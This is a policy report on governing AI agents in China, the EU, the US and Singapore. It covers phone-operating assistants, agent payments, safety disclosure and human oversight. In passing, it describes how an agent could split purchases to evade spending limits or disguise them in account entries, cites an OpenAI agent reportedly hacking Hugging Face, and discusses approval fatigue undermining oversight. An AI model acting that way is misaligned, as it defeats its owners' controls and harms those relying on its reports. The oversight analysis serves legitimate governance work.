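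Few popular apps seem to have agreed to let the assistant operate them. On the day the phone went on sale, a reporter for National Business Daily tried to use the assistant to post, order food and shop through WeChat, Xiaohongshu, Meituan and Taobao. It could not operate any of them, though it could operate ByteDance's products. Hsiao (2026), in *ByteDance's second AI-agent phone drops forced automation for permission*, concluded that the question was now whether apps will let a model operate a smartphone, rather than whether it can.

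Some owners of the new phone also had trouble when the assistant was apparently idle. From 24 September, they reported that Tencent's game Honor of Kings warned them about their device and forced them out. According to National Business Daily, the Doubao team said that its assistant had not touched the game and that Tencent had not given a clear reply. Nobody has confirmed the cause. If the Doubao team is right, the game may have been reacting to the phone itself rather than to anything the assistant did.

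When the 30 days ended on 14 October, ByteDance reversed the default. The assistant would gradually start to operate any app whose developer had not refused, in an order based on each app's level of risk. Developers can still refuse at any time, and ByteDance promises to respond within three working days. It also updates a public list of refusals every Wednesday.

By that evening the list had 155 apps, according to 东方财富网. Tencent and its affiliates accounted for 66, Alibaba's group for 23, the video company Kuaishou for 14 and the delivery company Meituan for 11. Yicai Global's *WeChat, Taobao, Honor of Kings Among 151 Apps to Reject Doubao Phone* (2026) reported that the list also included two large banks, the three main telecoms operators, and the AI apps DeepSeek, Kimi, Qwen and Yuanbao.

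Three weeks later, MIIT published its notice on devices with preinstalled agents, which conflicts with the new default. Under SAEP, the assistant eventually gets access if the developer says nothing, whereas the notice requires the developer's agreement. The NaviX Ultra was already licensed when the notice came out, so ByteDance may have some time to adjust, but its default looks hard to keep on new phones.

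ByteDance and Alibaba moved to disable customised humanlike agents in Doubao and Qwen because of binding rules on such services, before the rules took effect on 15 July 2026, according to *Are we human?* (Chen, 2026).

### Security, choice and competition

The platforms' best argument is that they can't easily tell a helpful agent from an attacker. Singapore Polytechnic's *Why ByteDance’s AI Phone Hit a Wall* (2025) attributes the warnings and logouts to the apps' security controls, which the assistant triggered by imitating human input. Malware can also simulate taps, so a bank that accepted all simulated taps to accommodate Doubao would weaken the protection of customers who have never used an agent. If malware took over the assistant and emptied an account, the customer would complain to the bank, and 央视新闻 notes that nobody has settled who would be responsible.

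The platforms also have a commercial case. They spent years building their users, data and traffic, and an outside assistant could turn their apps into suppliers the user never sees. 央视新闻 calls it somewhat idealistic to expect companies to hand over those users, data and traffic without a deal.

Agent makers can counter that the phone and the account belong to the user. Users can let a colleague order toner on their phone, so it seems odd that they can't let software do it. Zheng Senwen, an engineer at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Software, told CCTV News (央视新闻) that platforms' blanket controls often treat an agent the user has authorised as malicious cheating software.

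The competition argument is harder for Tencent to answer. Lawfare describes WeChat as a universe of its own, with bookings, payments and shopping. If Tencent can block every outside agent, its own agent may be the only one that can use those services for people, however good the others are.

The refusal list includes no reasons, but it offers some evidence that both security and rivalry were motives. Banks and telecoms operators don't obviously compete with Doubao and have a lot to lose from fraud, so security probably explains their refusals. A fraudster has much less to gain from operating a chatbot such as DeepSeek or Kimi, so rivalry is a likelier motive for those refusals, although the chatbot companies may also worry about automated copying of their models' answers.

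ByteDance has interests of its own. The assistant could use ByteDance's apps from the first day, so every refusal by a competitor also pushes users towards those apps. ByteDance also wrote SAEP, keeps the list, and controls the software that is supposed to follow it.

央视新闻 compares SAEP to the robots protocol, which websites use to tell search engines what they may copy, and which also began as a proposal before the whole industry adopted it. But a website can publish one robots file for every search engine, while SAEP covers only one company's assistant. If every phone maker had its own version, a small developer would have to respond to all of them. Zheng likes that SAEP brings disputes into negotiation earlier and makes it easier to reach millions of apps, but thinks it needs guidance from the authorities to become an industry standard. The declarations that MIIT wants app stores to collect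 could become that standard, and ByteDance would not control them.

The purchasing agent's owner is better off using an interface wherever the supplier offers one. With screen control, the agent could misread the screen and order 100 cartridges instead of 10, or a Taobao security check could lock the company's account in the middle of an order. Screen control makes more sense for a small supplier that will never build an interface, as long as the supplier agrees and a person approves the payment.

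### Paying through WeChat's AI card

Payment companies have built their own routes for agents. The simplest to follow is WeChat Pay's "AI card", which 财经网's *微信支付发布AI专属卡 WorkBuddy率先接入* (2026) describes. Tencent launched it on 17 June 2026, first for WorkBuddy, its own office agent for desktop computers. A purchase works like this:

1. The user opens the card inside WeChat and transfers money to it from the main balance.
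2. The user authorises WorkBuddy to use the card. WorkBuddy doesn't receive the account password and can't touch the main balance.
3. The user asks for something in the chat, and WorkBuddy finds it and prepares the order. At launch it could buy through Meituan, DoNews reported.
4. The user checks the order on the phone and confirms it. WeChat Pay won't release any money without this step.
5. WeChat Pay takes the price from the card. The user can move the remaining money back at any time.

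The only spending limit in this scheme is the balance, which the user chooses, whereas the purchasing agent has a limit of 5,000 yuan per order. If the user loaded 5,000 yuan onto the card, the agent could not complete an 8,000 yuan purchase by splitting it into two orders, because the second payment would fail. But the card would not stop a single foolish order for 4,900 yuan, so the person who confirms the order would have to catch it.

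Confirming every order protects the user well when orders are rare. It is less effective against a fake supplier with a convincing name, because the user sees only what the order screen shows. It also makes the automated spending that Tencent advertises less convenient. Tencent plans to open the card to other agent platforms that meet its access requirements.

### From confirming payments to confirming rules

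Ant's service is larger. Alipay had processed more than 300 million agent payments by the end of June, its chairman, Han Xinyi, said in a speech that Xinhua reported. At that time, Alipay and Tencent said that users confirmed every step involving money, according to Science and Technology Daily.

In September, Alipay announced three services that let users approve a rule in advance instead of reviewing each purchase. A user can authorise an agent to reorder a product at fixed intervals, to buy it when the price falls below a target, or to buy it as soon as it is back in stock. Zhidx, a Chinese technology site, reports that the agent then places the order automatically. This would suit the owner of the purchasing agent, who wants toner to arrive before anyone notices a shortage.

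Ant's main safeguard for such purchases is a system called APASS. When an agent tries to pay, APASS checks the agent's identity, the purpose of the purchase and the limits of the user's authorisation. If everything matches, the payment goes through. If something is doubtful, Alipay asks the user, and if the agent has clearly exceeded its authority, Alipay refuses the payment. APASS also keeps evidence that people can trace later.

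Alipay has announced a wallet agent that checks purchases made by another agent. If a user asks Alibaba's Qwen for a coffee, Qwen chooses the coffee. The wallet agent compares the order with the original request and the budget, and pays only after the user has the expected result. Using two agents is sensible because an agent that has misunderstood a request is unlikely to notice its own mistake. But both could be wrong if they read the same misleading product page.

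JD's technology arm went further in March with ClawTip, a service that lets an agent ask for prices, decide and pay on its own within a preset limit, according to IT Times, a Chinese technology newspaper.

| Service | Spending limit | When a person approves |
|---|---|---|
| WeChat AI card | Balance on the card | At every order |
| Alipay's automatic orders | Terms the user has authorised | In advance, and again if APASS has doubts |
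| JD ClawTip | Preset allowance | In advance |

IT Times also found problems in practice. One user lost 1,618 yuan after an AI model called up the wrong payment code. Others complained that a service had switched on AI payment by default, that it could come back on after they had turned it off, or that turning it off disabled important functions. User approval is a weak safeguard if the user never chose the service. Alipay's user agreement treats actions the AI helps carry out as the user's own, which puts much of the risk on the user.

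China's central bank is cautious about letting AI models decide on transactions. Its deputy governor Lu Lei said at a payments forum in August that models' outputs are partly random and their reasoning is hard to see, so blindly giving them that power would damage trust in payments. He added that existing rules and procedures for disputes are based on a human making the final decision. Under the payment industry's August pact, which the central bank guided, members are to sort agent payments by risk, set transaction limits and carry out "know your agent" checks, similar to those banks make on customers.

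Ouyang Rihui, an economist at the Central University of Finance and Economics, proposes more concrete rules in Science and Technology Daily. He says payment instructions should always need a second confirmation, and AI should never make an irreversible decision above a certain amount. He gives the example of a model that is told to "transfer 200" and sends two million. The September services seem not to meet the first rule, though a firm cap could still meet the second.

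In 财新网's *支付宝董事长韩歆毅：当Agent替人买单，如何做到“可信支付”？* (2026), Alipay chairman Han Xinyi listed identity, levels of autonomy and the boundaries of responsibility as unsettled issues. Alipay has given agents more autonomy anyway. By its own figures, the number of purchases it handled for agents grew sevenfold in five months.

### What companies publish about safety tests

A customer comparing these products would want to know how often each agent buys the wrong thing and how often a hidden instruction fools it. The *2025 AI Agent Index* (Duan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best comparative evidence on disclosure. It documents 30 leading agents, using public information and correspondence with their developers.

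The AI Agent Index covers 30 agents, of which American companies developed 21 and Chinese companies five. Only one of the five Chinese agents had a documented safety framework, meaning a published account of how the company identifies and limits risks, and only one had documented compliance standards. The Index notes that the companies may comply with standards without documenting it publicly.

Disclosure was also poor outside China. The AI Agent Index found no published results from internal safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents it covered, and no sign of testing by an outside party for 23. Even if all five Chinese agents were in both groups, at least 20 of the other 25 agents had no published internal results, and at least 18 had no sign of outside testing.

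The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* explains that developers test and describe the language model but say little about the agent they build on it. Only four of the 30 agents in the study had their own system card, a developer's report on a system's abilities, risks and tests. The danger comes from the tools and permissions developers add, so a model that refuses to write a fraudulent email may still pay a fraudulent invoice.

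The Index found that only one agent, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, cryptographically signed its requests so that websites could check where they came from. This matters to the dispute over screen control because, if signing became normal, platforms could more easily tell authorised agents from impostors. They could then no longer use the difficulty of telling them apart as a reason to block all agents.

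These figures cover only what companies publish, and a company that publishes nothing may still test a great deal. Chinese companies file some security assessments with CAC, and CAICT tests agents without publishing scores, so a regulator may have seen results that customers can't.

ByteDance published a white paper on privacy and security in the Doubao phone. *Doubao Phone* (2025), a translation by Phala, a company in the same line of business, describes how special hardware isolates the user's data and the AI models. This isolation protects messages and photos from snooping, but it doesn't show how often the assistant taps the wrong button. TechNode reports that in July 2026 Ant unveiled safety models for agents. These are also tools rather than tests of how safely Alipay's agents behave.

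There is even less evidence on Baidu, Huawei and Xiaomi. All three have signed at least one of the industry's pacts, and Huawei and Xiaomi will have to meet MIIT's conditions for phones with preinstalled agents. This doesn't establish how the companies review plug-ins, what they ask users to permit or how long they keep logs, though they may have safeguards in all three areas.

The Index describes products from 2025, before SAEP, the AI card and most of the Chinese documents on agents appeared, so the Chinese count of one in five may no longer hold.

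## The Western frameworks used for comparison

A developer selling the purchasing agent in Europe and the United States would find no single Western counterpart to the May 2026 Opinions. The European Union has a binding AI law that barely mentions agents. The US government has a project devoted to agents, but it aims to produce voluntary standards. Security specialists and the leading AI companies have written their own documents. Singapore isn't Western, but its government has published a framework specifically for agents, which makes it a useful comparison for both sides.

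### How the EU's AI Act covers agents

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, regulates AI systems mainly according to how they are used. It bans some practices, sets strict requirements for "high-risk" uses such as recruitment, and requires providers to tell people when they are dealing with AI. It has no separate category for agents, but it has rules for general-purpose AI models, the large models that most agents run on. The strictest of these rules depend on how capable a model is.

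The best argument for regulating by use is that an unfair rejection harms a job applicant equally whether an agent sends it or a recruiter copies it from a chatbot. Lawmakers also don't have to define "agent" precisely, or rewrite the law when engineers invent something else. But an agent's permissions can matter as much as its use. A purchasing agent that can make payments from the company's bank account can do more damage than one that can only compare prices.

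The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, a page of official answers, says the Act's existing definitions cover agents. An agent typically contains a general-purpose model and has an interface, which makes it an AI system, so the rules for general-purpose models and the rules for AI systems are both relevant. The Commission, the EU's executive, calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary".

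Some lawmakers had doubted this reading. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, warned that the legal definition may not capture agents' autonomous actions (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU Commission's preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question*). The definition refers to systems that generate outputs "such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions", and a bank transfer is not obviously any of these. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the point, but the Commission still seems to have the better argument, because "such as" leaves the list open and an agent has to decide to pay before it pays.

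The AI Act is only part of the law on agents in Europe. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) lists other laws that a provider may have to follow at the same time, including the EU's data protection regulation, the Cyber Resilience Act and the revised Product Liability Directive. As in China, a developer has to piece together its legal duties for an agent from laws on other subjects.

### The purchasing agent under the Act

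Buying office supplies isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the purchasing agent would probably avoid the strictest requirements, but the developer's advertising could change that. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) bases a system's classification largely on the purpose its provider describes in manuals, contracts and sales material. If the provider presents the system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat it as high-risk.

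A developer who sold the purchasing agent as "an assistant for any office task" might therefore have to meet the requirements for recruitment software, even if every customer used it only to buy office supplies. Excluding recruitment in the terms of service would not help if the advertisements suggested that the agent could be used for it. This could affect many agents, because developers often advertise them as versatile.

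The guidelines are not binding, and they were still a draft on 3 September, when the European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026) discussed them. Secure Privacy, a compliance software company, reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. In the EU, the provider first classifies its own product and the authorities supervise that decision, whereas Chinese regulators are to decide which uses to permit in sensitive sectors.

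The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) are much more specific about agents. They cover agents that negotiate, sign contracts or make purchases, if the agents may deal with people along the way. Such an agent should disclose that it is an AI and for whom it is acting. If the supplier's agent handed the toner negotiation to a salesperson, the purchasing agent would have to tell that person both things. The duty does not apply while the two agents exchange only machine messages that no person is meant to read.

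The Act itself requires only that people know they are interacting with an AI system. The duty to name the agent's principal comes from the Commission's interpretation, which is not binding, so a developer could challenge it in court. The Commission also suggests that the EU's digital identity wallets could hold verified proof of an agent's identity and authorisations. This would serve some of the same purposes as China's identity codes and could also help a supplier check what an agent is permitted to do.

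The rules on models apply further up the supply chain, to the company that makes the language model (its provider). A model's autonomy and use of tools can decide whether the Commission designates it as having "systemic risk". If it does, the provider must assess and reduce the model's risks, including those from its use in agents. A small developer that builds a purchasing agent on top of the model would not normally have these duties.

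### Dates and enforcement after the 2026 amendments

The EU postponed the high-risk rules in July 2026, shortly before most of them were due to apply. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the postponement to delays in establishing technical standards, national authorities and testing arrangements. The amendments entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

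| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on harmful practices, including some forms of manipulation |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Duty to tell people they are dealing with AI; the Commission's enforcement powers over models |
| 2 December 2026 | Marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market before August |
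| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | Requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

Systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply will generally have to comply only if their design later changes significantly. This exemption is hard to apply to agents, whose developers often replace the underlying model or add new tools. For example, adding a payment tool could turn an agent that only gives advice into one that makes payments, with little change to the rest of the software.

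The amendments also add the Act's first mention of agents. A new annex lists codes for the kinds of AI that testing bodies may be authorised to assess, and one code is for emerging technologies "including Agentic AI". The code creates no duties for people who make or use agents, but it suggests that lawmakers expect agents to need testers with particular expertise.

National authorities and the Commission began enforcing the Act's new rules on 2 August, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). Under the amendments, the Commission's AI Office generally supervises an agent if the same company or corporate group makes both the agent and its model. A national authority usually supervises an agent that a small company builds on someone else's model. The AI Office can demand access to the systems it supervises, inspect premises and impose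 fines. To force compliance, it can also impose daily penalties of up to 5 percent of a company's average daily income or turnover.

The European Commission may have too few staff to enforce the EU AI Act. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when the Commission gained the power to demand access to frontier models, Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Days earlier, an OpenAI agent had hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. By October, incidents at AI laboratories had become the first test of enforcement, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). In November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

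### The United States: voluntary standards for agents

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) does the main American work on agents. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the former US AI Safety Institute and the government's main contact for companies on AI testing, according to ANSI's *Mitigating Risks of AI Agent Systems* (2026). In January 2026, CAISI asked the public how to measure and improve the security of agents. On 17 February, it launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative.

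NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* sets out three lines of work: helping industry develop standards and keeping the United States in the lead in international standards bodies; supporting open-source protocols; and funding and carrying out research on agents' security and identity. NIST's reasoning is similar to that behind China's interconnection series: adoption will suffer if people don't trust agents or agents can't work together. The two governments differ more on who should write the standards. In China, state bodies issued a complete series, which companies had helped to draft. NIST wants companies and open-source communities to lead, while it holds meetings, looks for gaps and publishes "voluntary guidelines" (NIST, *AI Agent Standards Initiative*, 2026).

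The case for this approach is much the same as for industry-led tests in China: companies know their products best and can revise a text quickly. But a developer who gains little from a safety measure can ignore it, and the harm may fall on someone else. If a badly secured purchasing agent sends fraudulent orders, its developer may lose much less than the suppliers who ship the goods.

National rivalry is also an open motive. NIST speaks of "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier", and FDD's *Eyeing China’s Growth, NIST Launches New Standards Initiative for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank, presents the initiative as a response to China. Both governments therefore want common standards for agents, with each wanting its own side to shape them.

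Two other NIST projects deal with practical security. A concept paper on agent identity and authorisation, open for comment until 2 April, covers how organisations could apply existing identity standards to agents. In August 2025, NIST also proposed "control overlays" for AI, which adapt its general catalogue of security controls, already used by federal agencies, to particular kinds of system. One proposed overlay is for single agents and another is for systems of several agents.

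NIST's guidance could still gain force indirectly. The law firm Pillsbury advises financial institutions to take part early in NIST's work because the resulting standards may later influence procurement requirements and supervisors' actions. Recommended standards in China have a similar influence.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 is voluntary too. The law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. Under the accord, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the first auditors may start work before the standards are agreed. Still,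 the deadlines and outside auditors make the American companies' commitments easier to verify than those in the Wuzhen convention.

### Security lists and laboratory frameworks

OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, released its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* in December 2025. Four of the ten entries (hijacked goals, misused tools, abused identities and privileges, and poisoned memory) closely match the four classes of agent risk that TC260 published nine months later in Framework 3.0. The OWASP list also includes compromised add-ons, insecure messages between agents, and people's misplaced trust in what an agent tells them. Chinese and Western security specialists seem to agree on many of the ways agents fail, even though their governments regulate AI differently.

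A developer could use the OWASP list to test the purchasing agent now, without waiting for a regulator. The list is voluntary and does not specify how much risk is acceptable or who should decide.

The leading laboratories' frameworks (Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework) mostly concern severe harm from very capable models, such as help with biological weapons or major cyberattacks. Each company tests its models for dangerous abilities and commits to stronger safeguards when a model reaches a set level. Autonomy matters in these tests because a model that can work alone for days may do more damage. The frameworks offer little help with decisions such as whether an agent may spend 5,000 yuan.

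The laboratories have the best access to their own models and can test them before anyone else uses them. But they also write the frameworks and can revise them, so the objection to Chinese companies grading themselves applies here too. They face some outside pressure from the AI Act, which requires providers of models with systemic risk to manage that risk, and from a 2025 California law that requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it.

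### Singapore's framework for agents

The Singaporean regulator IMDA published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026 and has since revised it. The framework is mainly for organisations that deploy agents. Its four recommendations are to assess the risks and limit an agent's powers before using it, make particular people accountable for it, put technical controls in place, and help users understand their own responsibilities.

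For the purchasing agent's owner, much of this would resemble following TC260's July guide. The main difference is that TC260 concentrates on security, while IMDA also covers how managers should divide responsibility and train staff. The owner would have to decide, for example, which orders need a person's approval and who gives it.

The best argument for IMDA's voluntary framework is that companies can apply its advice immediately and the regulator can revise it as evidence comes in. The framework creates no new penalties, so a careless company risks punishment only if it breaks a law.

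### The instruments side by side

Most documents written specifically for agents, in China and elsewhere, do not bind companies, and most binding laws were drafted with other kinds of AI in mind. MIIT's November notice on phones and other devices is the clearest exception.

| Instrument | Issuer | Date | Does it bind companies? | Does it name agents? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **China** | | | | |
| Interim Measures on generative AI services | CAC and other agencies | 2023 | Yes | No |
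| May 2026 Opinions | CAC, NDRC and MIIT | 8 May 2026 | No, they direct officials | Yes |
| Interconnection standards (GB/Z 185-2026) | SAMR and SAC | June 2026 | No | Yes |
| Practice guide on deploying and using agents | TC260 | 1 July 2026 | No | Yes |
| Framework 3.0 | TC260 | 14 September 2026 | No | Yes |
| Wuzhen self-discipline convention | 20 organisations, led by CAICT | 4 November 2026 | No | Yes |
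| Notice on devices with preinstalled agents | MIIT | 6 November 2026 | Yes, through device licences | Yes |
| **European Union** | | | | |
| AI Act | European Parliament and Council | 2024, amended July 2026 | Yes, in stages to 2028 | Only in an annex on testing bodies |
| Transparency guidelines | European Commission | 20 July 2026 | No | Yes |
| **United States** | | | | |
| Control overlays for AI | NIST | Proposed August 2025 | No | Yes |
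| AI Agent Standards Initiative | CAISI at NIST | 17 February 2026 | No | Yes |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | White House and AI companies | 29 September 2026 | No | Covers AI in general |
| **Industry** | | | | |
| Laboratories' safety frameworks | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | Since 2023, revised since | Mostly voluntary | Mainly as a question of model autonomy |
| Top 10 for Agentic Applications | OWASP | December 2025 | No | Yes |
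| **Singapore** | | | | |
| Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI | IMDA | January 2026, revised since | No | Yes |

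## Human oversight: which decisions stay with people, and whether control can fail

Chinese, European and Singaporean documents all call for people to oversee AI systems, but they don't all protect the same people. The May 2026 Opinions mainly protect the user's authority over an agent. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, on human oversight, mainly protects anyone a system might harm, such as a job applicant it wrongly rejects. Both assume that people can stop a system when they want to, and experts in China and the United States disagree about how safe that assumption is.

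### The three classes of decision

Clause 6 of the Opinions calls for clear boundaries between decisions only the user may make, decisions that need the user's authorisation, and decisions the agent may make alone. In Geopolitechs' translation, users also keep the right to know about the agent's autonomous actions and "the ultimate decision-making authority" over them.

The Opinions don't list which decisions belong in which class, so developers and owners have to sort them. For the purchasing agent, reasonable criteria are how easily the company could undo an action and whether the action would loosen the agent's own limits.

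| Action | Who decides | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Read the stock list | Agent alone | It changes nothing |
| Compare a quotation with last quarter's price | Agent alone | It changes nothing |
| Ask a supplier's agent for a quotation | Agent alone | It commits the company to nothing |
| Enter a completed purchase in the accounts | Agent alone | An accountant can correct it |
| Order toner from the usual supplier for 3,800 yuan | Agent, authorised in advance | The order is routine and below the limit |
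| Accept another brand when the usual one is out of stock | Agent, authorised each time | The cartridges may not fit |
| Place a first order with a new supplier | Agent, authorised each time | The supplier may be a fraud |
| Sign a one-year supply contract | User only | It binds the company far beyond one order |
| Change the account number for paying a supplier | User only | One mistake would redirect every later payment |
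| Raise the 5,000 yuan limit | User only | The agent would be loosening its own controls |

The Opinions don't specify whether users have to authorise each action or can approve a rule in advance, as Alipay users do for automatic orders. Advance approval is a much weaker control, because the user agrees before seeing the order, and a limit per order doesn't stop the agent from splitting a large purchase into smaller orders.

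The owner's final say is only useful while an action can still be stopped or reversed. If the owner dislikes a request for a quotation, the agent can withdraw it, but after a payment goes through, the owner can only ask the supplier to return the money. Irreversible actions, even small ones, are therefore poorly suited to the class of actions the agent handles alone.

The right to know also depends on records the agent can't rewrite. An agent allowed to enter purchases in the accounts, a seemingly harmless task, could use the entries to disguise a split order. The owner would then need the payment service's records to discover it.

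In a company, "the user" can also be several people. An employee who asks the agent for toner is a user, but probably shouldn't be able to raise the agent's limit. The Opinions refer simply to users, so the company has to decide who holds which powers.

The idea that users should have the final say also appears outside China. Geopolitechs compares clause 6 to European discussions of "meaningful human control". *Consumer Agency and Control*, a set of principles for AI financial products from the American consumer group Consumer Reports, includes a right to understand, oversee and override what AI systems do on a person's behalf.

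Shenzhen's Intermediate People's Court and three research institutions published *司法领域智能体技术应用指南* (2026), a guide to using agents in the courts. It treats agents as assistants and warns that core judicial powers could become hollow if they pass to agents. For example, a judge could sign every judgment an agent drafts without breaking a rule, and would then keep the power to decide but hardly use it.

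### Two people for some decisions, and nobody on call for others

One of TC260's proposed standards, which covers how agents process data from collection to deletion, would add controls beyond a single person's approval. SESEC's *SAC/TC260 First Standards Week of 2026* (2026) describes the main ones. The system would check at key moments, such as a tool call or a write to long-term memory, that the agent was staying within its authorisation. The system would also pass on only the context a task needs. Summaries and other derived data would have to meet the same requirements as the original data.

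Stricter controls would apply to critical infrastructure, state authorities and automated high-risk operations. They include "mandatory human dual verification where necessary", which most naturally means that two people must check. For example, if a power company used an agent to process data for grid control, two engineers might have to confirm a high-risk operation. The phrase "where necessary" does not specify who decides when a second person is needed.

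A second reviewer helps most if the two people work separately and don't rely on the same order screen. For the purchasing agent, two-person checks would be excessive for a toner order but sensible for a change to a supplier's bank account, especially if one reviewer phones the supplier on a number from an old invoice.

The December 2025 draft of China's rules on AI companions required providers to have a person take over the conversation in high-risk situations, such as when a user expressed suicidal thoughts. AI Safety in China reports that Article 13 of the final April 2026 rules instead requires providers to take "necessary intervention measures including relevant assistance" and notify a guardian or emergency contact.

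AI Safety in China attributes the general softening of the rules to the difficulty of meeting some requirements at scale. If a service had 10 million daily users and one in a thousand triggered an alert, its staff would have to take control of 10,000 conversations a day, and many of the alerts would be false. But the change also removes a trained person from the conversations where one might matter most. A relative who receives the alert may be asleep or may be contributing to the user's problem.

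The final rules cover only services that offer continuous emotional interaction and exclude productivity assistants, so they don't apply to the purchasing agent. They are still a useful precedent, because Chinese regulators dropped a requirement for direct human control when it would have needed a very large staff. Agents that act for millions of people could pose the same problem.

### Article 14 and its Chinese and Singaporean counterparts

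Article 14 applies only to high-risk AI systems, from December 2027 at the earliest. Most of its five paragraphs have a partial counterpart in a Chinese document.

| Paragraph | What Article 14 requires | Nearest Chinese provision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Providers design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use | The Opinions call for built-in rules, guardrails, and joint review by people and machines |
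| 2 | Oversight aims to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights | Oversight keeps the agent within the law and the user's authorisation |
| 3 | Oversight matches the risk, the system's autonomy and its context; the provider builds some measures in and the deployer carries out others | Framework 3.0 puts compulsory human approval at key decision points |
| 4 | The overseer can understand the system, spot anomalies, guard against over-reliance, interpret results, override them and stop the system | Users have the right to know and the final say |
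| 5 | Two people separately confirm a match from remote biometric identification before the deployer acts on it | TC260's proposal adds two-person checks in some high-impact uses |

Both two-person rules target cases where a mistake could be very serious, but they apply at different points. The AI Act requires two people to check a system's result, such as a match between a face on camera and a wanted person. EU or national law can waive this check for police, border, migration and asylum authorities where it would be disproportionate, although these authorities have some of the strongest reasons to use such systems. TC260's check would cover what an agent does with data, and it specifically includes state authorities. The Chinese proposal is therefore broader on paper, but only the European rule is law.

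The AI Act sets stricter requirements for the overseer's competence than the Opinions do. The two people who confirm a biometric match must have the necessary competence, training and authority, and Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people who have all three. Article 14 also names automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. The Opinions call for public education about agents' risks, but they give users authority without requiring them to understand the system. That is reasonable for an agent that buys toner, since its owner knows better than any outside expert what the office needs. It is a bigger omission for an agent that reviews evidence or plans medical treatment.

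The two sides are closer on the power to stop a system. Under Article 14, the overseer must be able to bring a high-risk system to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar. CAC's proposed mandatory standard for agent applications covers human intervention in high-risk operations, automatic blocking of abnormal behaviour, and emergency shutdown, according to SESEC. China Mobile leads the drafting.

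The European condition that a system stop in a "safe state" is useful for agents, because a sudden stop can also do damage. If the owner halts the purchasing agent between ordering and paying, the supplier may ship goods that nobody pays for. A better stop function would finish or cancel the current order and refuse to start another.

Singapore's framework focuses on when people should step in. IMDA advises organisations to define checkpoints where an agent needs human approval, such as before high-stakes or irreversible actions. It considers automation bias a bigger concern as agents become more capable, so it also recommends regularly auditing the human oversight. The purchasing agent's owner could do this by occasionally adding a test order at ten times the normal price and recording whether the approver notices.

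Neither Article 14 nor clause 6 of the Opinions requires such audits. None of the three documents requires the purchasing agent's owner to appoint a competent approver, since the agent probably isn't high-risk under the AI Act and the other two documents don't bind companies.

### Whether people really check what they approve

Approval protects the owner only if someone reads the request. If the purchasing agent had to ask before looking at stock, checking prices, messaging the supplier, ordering, paying and updating the accounts, every purchase would produce six requests. With 40 purchases a day, the approver would get 240 requests, most for steps that could do little harm. After a week, many people would approve everything without reading the requests.

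Some of the best data come from coding agents. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published by Anthropic in February 2026, found that new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let the agent approve all its own actions in about 20 percent of sessions. Users who had been through about 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. Anthropic separately reported that users accepted 93 percent of the permission requests they received.

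Most requests from a coding agent may deserve approval, so a 93 percent approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often than new users did, in about 9 percent of its turns compared with 5 percent. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the work and intervening when something looked wrong.

Agents also work for longer without anyone intervening. Anthropic found that most of Claude Code's turns lasted less than a minute, but the longest 0.1 percent grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between autumn 2025 and January 2026. These figures cover only one company's product. They are also almost a year old, and agents can now complete much longer tasks, so unattended runs have probably become longer.

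Watching an agent and interrupting it when needed works reasonably well for programming, because a developer can usually undo a bad change before anyone uses the software. It works less well for purchases, because the payment service may have transferred the money by the time the owner notices a strange order. Experience with coding agents is therefore a poor reason to stop requiring human approval for payments.

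Landry Signé (2026) of the Brookings Institution identifies a similar trade-off in an article that the Chinese site Huxiu summarised. Authorising an agent in great detail cancels out the time it saves, while authorising it broadly lets it take routes nobody expected. Agents also act much faster than people can intervene. Human confirmation doesn't solve this if the user has already granted all the permissions the unexpected route needs.

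Owners have some choice over how independently a capable agent works. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay published by Columbia University's Knight Institute, defines five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Developers can make even a very capable agent consult the user before every action, and they can separately restrict its tools. An agent that can only use a calculator may be safe to run unattended overnight, but one that can pay suppliers needs closer supervision even if it is less capable.

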